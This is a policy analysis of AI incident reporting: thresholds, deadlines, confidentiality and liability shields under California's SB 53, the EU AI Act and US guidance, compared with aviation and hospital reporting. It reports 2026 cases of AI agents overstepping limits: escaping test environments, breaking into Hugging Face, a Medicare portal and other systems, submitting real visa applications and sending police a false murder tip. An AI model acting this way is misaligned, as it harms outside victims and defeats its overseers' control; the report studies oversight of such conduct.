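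*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Such a case would concern the companies' safety practices, so even if the Commission won, it might not settle whether they had to report the incidents.

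Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes the Commission as saying that OpenAI, by contrast, had filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. The article adds that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. An unclear threshold makes the number of formal reports hard to interpret, as it did with disengagements.

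### The 2026 incidents under each trigger

The table applies the two definitions to all five incidents, as if every law had been in force at the time. Except for California's entry for Hugging Face, the entries follow from the wording of the rules and the public facts of each incident.

| Incident | State laws | EU, listed harms only | EU, if serious cyberattacks count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No | Probably not | Yes, unless the testing exemption applies |
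| Medicare statistics portal | Very unlikely | Probably not | Doubtful, because there is no known effect in the EU |
| Gemini's three break-ins | Very unlikely | Probably not | Depends on where the companies are and how serious the break-ins were |
| US visa applications | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Very unlikely, because the model used a public form |
| False murder tip | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Very unlikely, for the same reason |

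The last two incidents show why adding cyberattacks to a list of harms isn't enough. A false tip about a murder could have sent police after an innocent person, but the model didn't need to hack anything to send it. Under any of these laws, the tip would probably have been reportable only if it had led to something worse.

Older US laws did not clearly require a report of any of the incidents either. Merken and Scarcella explain that a listed company has four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after deciding that it matters to investors. Every state also requires companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked. But OpenAI was not a listed company, three break-ins are unlikely to matter much to investors in a company as large as Google's parent, and most of the known attacks by AI agents exposed no personal data. Data-breach laws also usually rely on the hacked company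 to report the attack, which it can do only if it notices it.

### A high threshold or a low one?

Suppose that AI developers' systems cause 10,000 unwanted events in a year (all numbers here are invented). Two lead to a death or injury, 98 cause other harm outside the company, 900 are near misses, and 9,000 are minor breaches of a developer's own rules. A regulator needs two hours to read each report.

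| Events above the threshold | Reports | Reading time | What the regulator doesn't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or injury | 2 | 4 hours | 98 other harms and 900 near misses |
| Any harm outside the company | 100 | 200 hours | 900 near misses |
| Harm or near miss | 1,000 | 2,000 hours | 9,000 minor breaches |
| Every unwanted event | 10,000 | 20,000 hours | Nothing, if companies comply |

Under the highest threshold, the regulator has few reports to review but learns very little. Two reports are too few to show a pattern, and the regulator doesn't hear about the near misses that might have warned of both injuries. A law that covered near misses might have required OpenAI to report its alert of 27 June, two weeks before its agents entered Hugging Face.

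With the lowest threshold, reading the reports takes about 12 full-time employees, and only one report in 100 describes harm to anyone outside the company. The regulator could easily overlook that report. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, lists how to triage incident information among the choices California still has to make. Software could do much of the sorting, but somebody would still have to decide which reports to follow up with a phone call.

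The real number of near misses could be much higher than in this example. OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face breach covered billions of training and test runs. If one run in a million counted as a near miss, every billion runs would produce 1,000 reports.

A low threshold also leaves companies less to decide. Under a high threshold, a developer has to judge whether a risk was "catastrophic" or a harm "serious" before the regulator receives a report, and it has an incentive to judge leniently. A rule that required a report whenever an agent entered another organisation's computers without permission would not depend on a judgement of severity. It would have covered the Hugging Face, Medicare and Gemini incidents, but not the visa applications or the police tip.

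### How doubt about the threshold weakens a fine

The break-even model from earlier gives a rough estimate of how much an unclear threshold matters. In the model, a company loses $9.9 million if it reports an incident, and $10 million plus any penalty if it hides the incident and gets caught. Suppose the company has yearly sales of $20 billion and receives the maximum fine, which would be 3% of sales, or $600 million. The table shows the chance of exposure above which reporting is cheaper.

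| Maximum fine | The law clearly requires a report | The company sees a 10% chance that it does |
|---|---|---|
| California, $1 million | 9.9 ÷ 11 = 90% | 9.9 ÷ 10.1 = 98% |
| EU, $600 million | 9.9 ÷ 610 = 2% | 9.9 ÷ 70 = 14% |

California's fine is too small to have much effect on whether a company reports an incident, however clear the law is. In the EU, a company that expects the maximum fine would report a clearly covered incident even if it thought the incident was very unlikely to be exposed. If the company doubts that the law applies, the chance of exposure would have to be about nine times as high to make reporting worthwhile.

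The table probably overstates the EU's advantage, because regulators rarely impose the maximum penalty and the AI Office has not yet opened a formal case against either company. The table also uses the cost of a public disclosure. A confidential report should cost a company less, which makes reporting more attractive under both laws.

### Deadlines that start when the company finds out

The time between an incident and a report has two parts:

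total delay = time until the company discovers the incident + time until it reports

The deadlines in these laws limit only the time between finding an incident and reporting it. Suppose one developer checks its logs every day, finds an incident after two days and reports it on day 17. Another reads its logs twice a year, finds a similar incident after 150 days and reports it on day 165. Both comply with a 15-day deadline, as does a third developer that never reads its logs and so finds nothing to report.

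The careful developer may even look worse than the others because it files more reports, just as a carmaker with automatic crash alerts would.

A shorter deadline can still help when a company knows about an incident and waits. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August and emailed the Australian agency on 10 September. If the breach had been reportable, a 15-day deadline would have required a report by 27 August at the latest, and a 72-hour deadline by 15 August.

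Shortening the deadline from 15 days to three would have made little difference for Anthropic's first visa application, which the company took between 113 and 152 days to find. The change would have saved 12 days, or at most about 9% of the total delay.

It can also be unclear when a company has discovered something. The reporting period might start with an automated alert, an engineer's suspicion or the end of an investigation. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI has apologised for its handling of the Medicare breach and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. The Code of Practice deals with this fairly well, because the period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and the first report can be incomplete.

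A report to a regulator may not reach the victim in time. Reports under SB 53 go to a state emergency agency and those under Article 55 go to the AI Office, but neither requires the developer to warn an organisation whose systems its agent has entered. Services Australia, for example, needed to know about the weakness in its portal much more urgently than the California agency did.

Lawmakers could encourage developers to look for incidents by requiring a minimum level of monitoring, with a separate penalty for failing to do it. They could also start the reporting period when a reasonably careful developer would have found the incident. A court would have to decide what reasonable care involves, which is hard while monitoring methods are changing quickly, but a developer could no longer protect itself by not reading its logs.

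### The White House's demand for immediate disclosure

In October 2026, the White House AI task force demanded that companies immediately disclose incidents like Anthropic's, but the demand doesn't seem to be based on any law that requires such reports.

Merken and Scarcella found in September that no federal system generally required companies to disclose dangerous AI behaviour they discovered. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report escapes. A bill in Congress would require reports of behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. The leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, but it is voluntary and its main commitments concern internal controls and audits.

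A company might comply anyway to avoid angering a government that is also its customer and regulator. But the demand is hard to apply without a written definition of how serious an incident must be and when "immediately" begins, so a company that doesn't report a borderline case has broken no identifiable rule.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has firmer powers. It can act against a company that misrepresents the safety of its products, for example by concealing a known weakness. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of an Axios report. Such demands can uncover incidents that a company did not disclose, but only once the FTC decides to send them.

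### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance, published proposals for fixing the state and EU rules in September 2026. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that lawmakers:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses
2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
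4. require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it
5. specify which data developers must preserve
6. encourage early and candid reports by testing safe harbours, which limit the legal consequences of reporting
7. make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do, and share the lessons across the industry

The second recommendation would probably have made the biggest difference in 2026, since all five incidents happened during training or testing. It would also largely settle the dispute over the EU's exemption. The definition of harm would still exclude most of the incidents, so lawmakers would need to adopt the first recommendation too.

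Near misses would be harder to include in practice, because the term could cover anything from an agent that nearly deletes a hospital's records to one that tries a blocked web address. Lawmakers could start with a short list of events that a developer can recognise from its logs, such as a model leaving its test environment or using a password that nobody gave it.

Tracing agents and preserving data would help people discover incidents, which the reporting deadlines don't address. Hugging Face could describe its attacker's behaviour but not identify the developer, and the Philadelphia police didn't know that an AI model had written the tip they received. If an agent's messages and web requests carried a reliable identifier, victims could report incidents themselves. But an agent that has broken out of its test environment might not keep the identifier, so developers would need to build it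 into something the agent can't change.

GovAI bases its case for independent investigations on what happened after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood Research to investigate, and they drew useful lessons, but the investigation was voluntary and too limited in scope to answer some important questions. Unlike aviation law, the EU's rules don't require an outside investigation or the routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

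### Compulsory above the line, voluntary below it

Combining compulsory and voluntary reporting would make the exact threshold less important. CSET proposed this in March 2024, when it found no significant effort in US law to set up AI incident reporting. Companies would have to report the most serious events and could volunteer others. The public, journalists and watchdog groups would also report incidents, which CSET calls citizen reporting. In its survey of existing efforts, CSET found only two organisations that actively collected AI incidents this way.

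In the invented example above, a regulator could require the 100 reports of harm outside the company and invite companies to volunteer the 900 near misses. The regulator would then have a fairly complete record of the worst events and some information about the rest. If companies volunteered 10% of the near misses, it would receive 190 reports instead of 1,000, few enough for a small team to read carefully. But the 90 near misses would be a poor basis for statistics, because companies would choose which ones to share.

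Companies have the same reasons to keep quiet about events below the reporting threshold as they had before the law existed. Some events may also fall just below the threshold because the company classified them leniently. Voluntary reporting of these events therefore works only if it is safe and useful for the company, as confidential systems in aviation try to ensure.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and identifies seven choices that designers of such systems have to make. Applying these choices to California's law shows that much of GovAI's plan concerns matters other than the threshold.

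| Choice | California's SB 53 | What GovAI would change |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Evidence about AI risks for future policy | More emphasis on learning across the industry |
| Who sends and receives reports | Frontier developers and the public report to the Office of Emergency Services | Better tracing of agents, which could help outsiders report |
| Type of incident | Stolen weights, loss of control, catastrophic harm, deception of the developer | Explicitly include training, testing and internal use |
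| How far the risk has materialised | Mostly actual death, injury or catastrophe | Near misses as well |
| Enforcement | Fines of up to $1 million | Safe harbours to encourage early reports |
| Anonymity of the reporter | The state knows the developer, but its yearly summary is anonymised | No specific change |
| What happens after a report | A yearly public summary | Independent investigations, plans to fix failures, shared lessons |

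The study's working definition of an incident includes near misses. The study also distinguishes agencies that regulate an industry from those that don't. A developer may report more freely to an agency that can't punish it, but that agency also can't order it to fix anything.

### Open models and the companies that use them

Rules for frontier developers work best when the developer can see what its model does. When somebody runs an open-weight model on their own computers, the developer receives no logs. Suppose a small retailer lets such a model run its online shop, and the model breaks into a supplier's website. The developer doesn't know about the break-in, and the retailer has no duty under SB 53 because it has never trained a frontier model.

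Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act misses a growing share of the danger because it identifies frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them. They say this can't account for agents, whose risk also depends on how independently they act, which tools they can use and where they are deployed. A fairly weak model that controls a company's bank account may be more dangerous than a stronger one that only answers questions. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads.

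They want reporting to cover everyone from the developer of a model to the businesses that build and run agents with it. The AI Act partly does this by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to tell the provider about serious incidents. But that duty is among those the EU has postponed, and many agents won't count as high-risk anyway.

If the duty were extended to small companies, many would probably ignore it, and others would send in every error message to be safe. The few frontier developers can afford lawyers and monitoring teams, but a ten-person business may not know that its agent has done anything reportable. Matias and Zhang propose infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper. This could matter more for a small business than for OpenAI, because the cost of preparing a report may be a larger share of what the small business stands to lose by reporting.

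Lawmakers could begin with intermediaries, such as cloud providers that host agents or firms that sell them to thousands of shops. These companies see many more incidents than any one customer and could keep standard logs for all their customers. This would still miss a retailer that runs a downloaded model on its own computer. If that retailer's agent broke into a supplier's website, the supplier would be the most likely to report it, but only if it noticed the break-in and could tell that an AI agent was responsible.

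## Does confidential, non-punitive reporting bring in more reports?

Confidential, non-punitive reporting probably brings in more reports, but it can still miss most incidents. Denmark's aviation regulator received half as many reports after a transparency law forced it to reveal their contents, and far more after a later law guaranteed confidentiality. In US hospitals, voluntary reporting systems missed most of the harm that researchers found in patients' records.

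A system is non-punitive if it promises not to penalise reporters, within stated limits, for what their reports reveal. This helps people who know about an incident but are afraid to report it, but not people who don't realise one has happened. Confidentiality is also easier to maintain for one pilot among many thousands than for one of a handful of AI developers.

### One pilot's report

Suppose an airline pilot mishears an instruction from air traffic control and descends 500 feet too low. The pilot notices, climbs back, and lands safely. The pilot can report this near miss to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which the US space agency NASA has run since 1976. Air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use it too. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens next:

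1. **Filing.** The pilot submits a form online or by post, and NASA stamps it with the date and time.
2. **Screening.** Two analysts, typically experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read the report within five working days. If it describes a continuing hazard, they can send an alert, without the pilot's name, to whoever can fix it.
3. **Analysis.** NASA combines reports about the same event and chooses some for detailed study. An analyst may phone the pilot to clarify what happened.
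4. **Removal of identities.** NASA returns the top strip of the form to the pilot as proof of filing, and removes the name, address and time stamp from its own records.
5. **Publication.** After a final check, the anonymous record enters a public database, and NASA destroys the original report.

One 2023 alert concerned confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. An airport representative replied that the area met the standards, but that the airport would enlarge and move a painted "X" so that pilots wouldn't mistake the closed pavement for a taxiway. NASA couldn't have ordered the change, because it has no authority over airports.

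From 2014 to 2023, NASA received about 928,000 reports and issued about 1,560 alerts, or about one for every 600 reports. The other reports can still be useful to researchers who search the database for patterns.

### Why the regulator doesn't run it

The ASRS grew out of a crash that a shared warning might have prevented. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew had an incident that foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 two months later. United told its own pilots, but according to NASA's account of the programme's origins, there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

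The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in May 1975 and brought in NASA the following year. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article by the pilots' association AOPA, the FAA recognised that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program". The FAA still funds the system and provides the incentive to report, while NASA runs it as a neutral party.

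The incentive is a waiver of punishment. If the FAA finds that a pilot broke a rule, it can still record the violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it didn't involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence
- the FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years
- the pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have

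The returned strip is this proof. Pilots get no protection if they deliberately fly too low or if their mistake causes an accident.

The waiver gives pilots a selfish reason to report, while most reporting systems offer only the satisfaction of helping other people. Suppose a suspension would cost a pilot $20,000 in lost pay, and the pilot sees a 5% chance that the FAA will pursue the mistake. The waiver is then worth $1,000 to the pilot for filling in a form.

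### More than 100,000 reports a year

| Period | Reports to the ASRS |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 90,100 |
| 2019 | 107,879 |
| 2020 | 65,656 |
| 2023 | 106,087 |
| First half of 2025 | About 11,000 a month |

The 2025 figure comes from the Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (ACSF, 2025), which also discusses the foundation's own reporting programme. At the 2025 pace, the ASRS would have received about 132,000 reports that year.

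These totals don't measure how often pilots make mistakes. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, but the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, so the fall is weak evidence about the safety of each flight. The ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. That doesn't mean flying became 22 times as dangerous, because there were also more flights, people could file online, and employees' reports to other safety programmes reached NASA electronically. Two pilots may also report the same event, since each wants the waiver.

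A fall in reports can be hard to interpret. ACSF's programme received 210 reports in January 2025 and 146 in June, while regulatory violations fell from six to none. ACSF suggested that winter weather and holiday traffic might have raised the January figure, that safety might have improved, or that fewer employees were taking part. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, thought lower participation might be the more likely explanation, because reporting elsewhere remained high. The fall in violations suggests instead that safety improved, but there were only six in January.

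The ASRS shows that a confidential system can attract a very large number of reports for decades, but not how many it would have received without the promise of confidentiality or what share of reportable events it captures.

### Denmark breaks a promise, then makes a stronger one

Denmark provides better evidence because its rules changed twice. In 1997, a freedom-of-information law forced the aviation regulator to reveal the contents of incident reports. Airlines and other operators complained, and accident investigators stopped giving the regulator supplementary information. Denmark's Civil Aviation Administration (2007) said in a presentation that it received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996.

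Denmark's parliament unanimously changed the law in 2001. The new law required pilots and controllers to report incidents, but protected them from penalties and made it an offence to breach their confidentiality. This account comes from SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, which draws on an article by the head of incident investigation at the country's air traffic control company.

In the first two years of the Danish system, from August 2001 to July 2003, reports about flights rose by more than 75%, according to a paper for a conference of ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency. A new type of report for air traffic control also brought in many events that nobody had previously reported. The regulator received 3,617 reports altogether in 2002.

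The new promise can't account for the whole increase, because the same law made reporting compulsory. The regulator also replaced its form for flight incidents, so the before and after figures may not cover exactly the same events. Much of the increase in air traffic control reports came from a new category. Publicity about the law could also have encouraged people to report.

The fall in 1998 is better evidence because the regulator didn't announce a new form or a new duty to report at the same time. Other causes are possible, but the operators' complaints make disclosure the obvious explanation.

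The 75% rise under the new law may mostly have restored reports that the regulator had lost. For every 100 reports it received in 1996, it received 50 in 1998. If reporting hadn't recovered by 2001, a 75% increase would have raised the number from 50 to about 88. This calculation assumes that both sources counted roughly the same kinds of report, which isn't certain.

In 2000, Dutch police prosecuted three air traffic controllers over a runway incident at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport two years earlier. FlightGlobal cites the effect on incident reporting as evidence that punishment discourages staff from coming forward. An independent study for Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic management, found that safety had improved in every respect except incident reporting and data sharing. According to another FlightGlobal article, a Eurocontrol official blamed the lack of legal protection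 for reporters in most European states.

None of this evidence separates the effect of confidentiality from that of immunity. Denmark's 1997 change removed only confidentiality, which suggests that confidentiality matters even without new penalties. The 2001 law restored confidentiality and added immunity at the same time.

### What hospital staff didn't report

Hospitals allow a stricter test because researchers can search patients' medical records for harm and then check whether anyone reported it.

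In 2011, David Classen and colleagues compared three ways of detecting harm from treatment among 795 patients at three large US hospitals. In the first, trained reviewers searched the patients' records for "triggers", such as an order for a drug that reverses an overdose, and then looked for harm that the treatment had caused. Doctors checked the reviewers' findings. The other two methods were the hospitals' voluntary reports and a standard set of safety indicators calculated from billing data.

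| Method | Harmful events found | Share of the 393 found by any method |
|---|---|---|
| Review of patients' records | 354 | 90% |
| Indicators from billing data | 35 | 9% |
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 1% |

The 1% figure is a poor measure of how well the hospitals' reporting systems worked by their own standards. The record review counted harm from treatment even if nobody had made a mistake, but staff often think of an incident as an error. Reporting systems can also collect near misses, which may not appear in a patient's record.

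In a 2012 study, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services avoided part of this problem by starting with known cases of harm. Doctors had already identified these cases by reviewing the records of a national sample of patients who left hospital in October 2008 and were covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. The inspector general then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems had captured each case.

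The hospitals' systems had captured about 14% of the events. Administrators explained the other 86%:

| What happened | Share of all harmful events |
|---|---|
| Staff reported the event | 14% |
| Staff usually reported such events but didn't this time | 25% |
| Staff didn't think such an event was reportable | 61% |

In the largest group, staff might have seen no error, or thought the harm was an expected side effect of treatment. A promise not to punish them would have made little difference, because they didn't think they had anything to report.

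Even if fear explained every case in the 25% group, removing it would have raised the share captured only from 14% to 39%. Forgetfulness and lack of time presumably explain some of those cases, so the real gain would have been smaller. However, the explanations came from administrators, and a nurse who was afraid to report an event might well have told a manager that it hadn't seemed reportable.

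Hospital systems are also less attractive to use than the ASRS. A nurse usually reports to their own employer instead of an outside body, and gets nothing like a pilot's waiver. Some hospital reports are protected in lawsuits, but this mostly benefits the hospital.

The aviation and hospital results are compatible. Aviation researchers saw the number of reports change when the rules changed, while hospital researchers saw how much harm staff left unreported. A system that captured 5% of events could double its reports and still miss 90%.

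AI developers could run a similar test by sampling their agents' logs and checking whether staff had reported the incidents in them. Some staff, like the nurses, would not have reported an incident because they had not recognised it. At Anthropic, for example, nobody could have reported the false visa applications until somebody recognised them in the transcripts.

### A promise to a company

Aviation's waiver protects individual licence holders. AI engineers have no licence for a regulator to suspend, and their company faces most of the lawsuits and bad publicity. A company considering a confidential report therefore cares more about whether the report will stay secret than about a waived fine.

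The break-even model can show how much this matters. Suppose, as before, that an incident costs a company $10 million if it becomes public and another $5 million if the company hid it. Suppose also that the company can report confidentially to a government agency. The incident may still become public, either because the report leaks, with probability *q*, or because the incident comes to light by other means, with probability *p*. In either case, a company that reported loses $10 million but avoids the extra $5 million.

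Filing costs $0.1 million and brings $0.2 million in goodwill, so the expected cost of a confidential report, in millions of dollars, is:

0.1 − 0.2 + 10 × (p + q − pq)

The expected cost of hiding the incident is still 15 × p. Setting the two equal gives the break-even chance of exposure by other means:

| Chance that the report leaks | Break-even chance |
|---|---|
| 100% (the same as reporting publicly) | 66% |
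| 50% | 49% |
| 30% | 36% |
| 5% | 7% |

A company that sees a 30% chance of an incident coming out anyway would stay silent if it thought a report was just as likely to leak, but would report if it put the chance of a leak at 5%. Danish law makes it an offence to disclose a report, which lowers the chance of a leak in a way that an agency's assurance can't.

A leak in this sense can happen without anyone revealing a name. In 2023, NASA received about 408 reports on an average working day, so one pilot who missed an altitude instruction was hard to pick out. But only a few companies train the most capable AI models. If an anonymous summary described a model breaking into an AI platform in July 2026 while looking for answers to a hacking test, most people in the industry would recognize OpenAI and Hugging Face.

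To better hide the source of a report, the agency could publish less detail, wait longer to publish, or combine several companies' reports. For example, it could describe a fault only after three developers had reported something similar, but the warning might then come too late for a fourth. Under that rule, the agency might never describe an unusual incident, because too few developers would report one like it, and unusual incidents can be the most useful to know about.

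NASA's practice of deleting reporters' identities would also be harder to copy for AI incidents. A pilot can often explain a missed instruction in one phone call, but an incident such as the Hugging Face breach can take weeks to reconstruct from logs. If an agency had deleted the company's name in the first week, it couldn't have asked the company more questions later.

### Employees who report on their own

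Many people inside an AI company may know about an incident that the company prefers to keep quiet. Confidential reporting by employees could reveal these incidents, as it does in aviation, where pilots can report to NASA without their airline's permission. But the main risk for an AI company's employees is losing their jobs, so a waiver of government penalties wouldn't help them much.

In *Message Incoming*, a proposal for a voluntary national reporting hub, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) asked where a whistleblower at an AI laboratory would go. California has since partly answered that question with SB 53. Its whistleblower provisions, in force since January 2026, bar frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. Large developers must also provide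 an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the whistleblower monthly updates on the investigation.

The law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers them only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. An engineer outside the safety team who finds that an agent filed false visa applications might meet neither condition. California's general whistleblower law could protect an engineer who reports a suspected crime, but it gives little protection to one who reports a strange but lawful event.

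Since November 2025, the European Union's AI Office has had an anonymous reporting channel for people with inside knowledge of AI developers. It is for suspected violations of the AI Act, so a reporter may be unsure whether the Act covers an incident, as lawyers were after the Hugging Face breach.

Anonymity is also hard to keep within a small team. If only four people saw an agent leave its test environment, the employer can tell that one of them wrote any report detailed enough to be useful. Laws against retaliation therefore matter more in AI than in aviation, since the employer may guess who reported even if the agency never reveals the name.

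### The Frontier Model Forum's exchange

AI companies already have a confidential channel among themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the agreement behind it in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. The Forum's member companies signed the agreement in March 2025, and Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI take part.

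They can, for example, warn each other about ways to bypass a model's safeguards or about a model's ability to act autonomously. The agreement allows a company to use what it receives to improve its safety tests or incident response plans, but not to gain a commercial advantage.

The exchange solves part of the problem that the United crew's experience exposed in 1974, because a warning can now reach other companies. It also reduces free-riding, since outsiders can't use the information. The Frontier Model Forum calls the first year's results "promising" and credits the exchange with concrete improvements at member companies. But it doesn't say how many reports there were or give any examples, so outsiders can't judge whether members share their worst failures or mostly routine warnings about hackers.

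The Forum argues that near misses should generally be shared through voluntary exchanges rather than compulsory reports, because companies would share less if sharing a near miss could trigger a legal duty to report it. Denmark's experience in 1997 supports the general point that people withhold information when they lose control over where it goes. The argument also suits the Forum's members, who would face fewer legal duties if lawmakers accepted it.

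The reporters' own industry body runs the arrangement, so it lacks the independence of the ASRS. It was still operating, and the Forum planned to admit more developers and explore sharing information with governments. For now, its terms are much better suited to reports about an agent's hacking skills than to reports of a false tip to the police.

### The federal practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. The guidance includes a route for reporting near misses to the government and sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. "Super intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI in general.

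The guidance defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits or safeguards its operator has set. Such an event counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. A near miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

These definitions cover far more incidents than California's reporting threshold does. The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches clearly fit, as does the visa application case. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but when that failed to load, it found the real form and submitted it. The false murder tip probably fits too, since the guidance mentions unauthorised communication with outsiders. Gemini's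 break-ins are less clear, because the tester had told it to hack a company with the same name.

An event also becomes a "near miss" earlier under the guidance than under the definition used for AI incidents in general. For example, the rule-breaking that OpenAI's staff noticed in late May could already have been a control incident, even though they knew of no harm outside the company.

Three of the ten practices concern reporting: coordinating with the people affected, notifying the government, and sharing information publicly. According to Hoefer, the guidance creates channels for reporting both incidents and near misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA. Companies should also give outsiders a way to report incidents to them. This could have helped the Philadelphia police if they had suspected that an AI had written the murder tip they received.

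There could be many incidents to report. Johnson (2026) writes in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes from test environments may have happened over the summer.

The arrangement resembles the ASRS in that none of the three agencies has a general power to punish AI developers. But voluntary guidance can't waive another agency's penalties or stop a court from ordering a company to hand over its records, so a candid report could still help a plaintiff or prosecutor, as Hoefer points out. The Federal Trade Commission demanded safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic two days before the guidance came out.

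The White House task force, by contrast, had said that disclosure was not optional. It put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches and other incidents to the government. A developer deciding whether to voluntarily report a near miss would reasonably want to know whether the report would stay with NIST or reach the task force.

The practices remain voluntary. On 20 October, NSA (2026) urged organisations to adopt them. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published two weeks later, still listed sharing incident information among NIST's areas for future work.

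### H.R. 9333

The U.S. Congress could give the federal programme a firmer legal basis. The *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (H.R. 9333, 2026) would direct NIST to develop a voluntary programme for reporting flaws in AI systems. Representative Deborah Ross introduced it on 18 June with one Republican and one Democratic co-sponsor, and the House referred it to its science committee.

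According to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, NIST would work with CISA on common definitions, technical standards and a national database. Quiver Quantitative's *H.R. 9333* says "flaw" would include accidents, failures and misuse as well as security weaknesses, even if nobody had acted maliciously, so anyone reporting an agent's mistaken visa application would not need to decide whether it was a hack.

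The committee's summary doesn't mention immunity or guaranteed confidentiality, which were the main incentives in Denmark and at NASA. A national database without them might hold better organised reports than today's public databases but still depend on companies' goodwill. According to Shostack + Friends Blog, a workshop at Harvard on applying aviation's methods to cybersecurity similarly found that companies were unlikely to cooperate fully with voluntary investigations.

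H.R. 9333 doesn't appear to have become law. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, although its sponsors could reintroduce it.

### Keeping secrets from victims

Confidentiality can harm the people a report is meant to protect. If OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach only to a US agency, in confidence, Services Australia couldn't have fixed its portal, and Australians couldn't have asked why an American company's agent had been inside a government system.

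The usual reply is that the agency can publish what it learns without naming the source. NASA does this through an anonymous database, which receives more than 2,000 searches a month, and a newsletter that retells reports as lessons, which had over 33,200 email subscribers in 2023. An alert can also describe a hazard in detail without identifying the reporter, as the one about Los Angeles airport did. An AI agency could similarly warn that AI agents had been finding passwords in shared files, and recommend a fix.

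Summaries work less well for accountability. A hospital can learn from them how AI agents tend to fail, but not which developer's agents fail most often. Publishing counts for each developer would provide that information, but it would also punish the developers that reported most, which confidentiality was supposed to prevent.

The ASRS largely avoids this conflict because its waiver excludes accidents and crimes. Investigators handle crashes in public, and NASA collects reports of mistakes that hurt nobody. An AI programme could likewise offer confidentiality for near misses and internal failures but not for incidents that affected an outside person or organisation.

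Alternatively, the agency could accept a confidential report of any incident if the developer had already warned the victims. The victims could then fix the weakness and decide whether to go public. Some developers would report less as a result, since victims are free to talk to journalists or lawyers. But without the condition, the agency might hold a report about a break-in that the victim still hadn't discovered.

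## Would liability shields make companies more candid?

Liability shields would probably make some companies more candid, but mainly those that run a real risk of getting caught if they hide an incident. A liability shield is a legal rule that limits how others can use a report, or the conduct it describes, against the reporter. The federal practices of October 2026 don't include one, although according to Hoefer they ask AI developers to write root-cause analyses and after-action reports, which could be very useful to a plaintiff.

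US authorities have already tried liability shields in hospitals, cybersecurity and environmental protection. The results give more support for protecting reports than for excusing the harm they describe.

### Four shields, one incident

Suppose a software company sells clinics an AI agent that manages appointments. After an update, the agent cancels 400 appointments at one clinic without telling anyone. One patient gets her cancer scan four months late, and the delay costs her $2 million in treatment and lost earnings. The agent's logs record the cancellations. Before the update, an engineer had emailed a manager to warn that nobody had tested it. After the incident, the company writes a report for a government agency explaining how the skipped test led to the cancellations.

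An evidence bar would keep that report out of court. The patient couldn't demand it or quote from it, but she could still obtain the logs and the email, and her lawyer could question the engineer under oath.

A penalty discount would lower the fine for a company that reports itself, for example from $1 million to $250,000. The discount wouldn't affect the patient's lawsuit, and she could use the report to support her case.

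Sharing immunity would protect the company from lawsuits over passing on information. For example, the clinic might otherwise sue because the report included its confidential data. This immunity wouldn't stop the patient's lawsuit, which is over the late scan.

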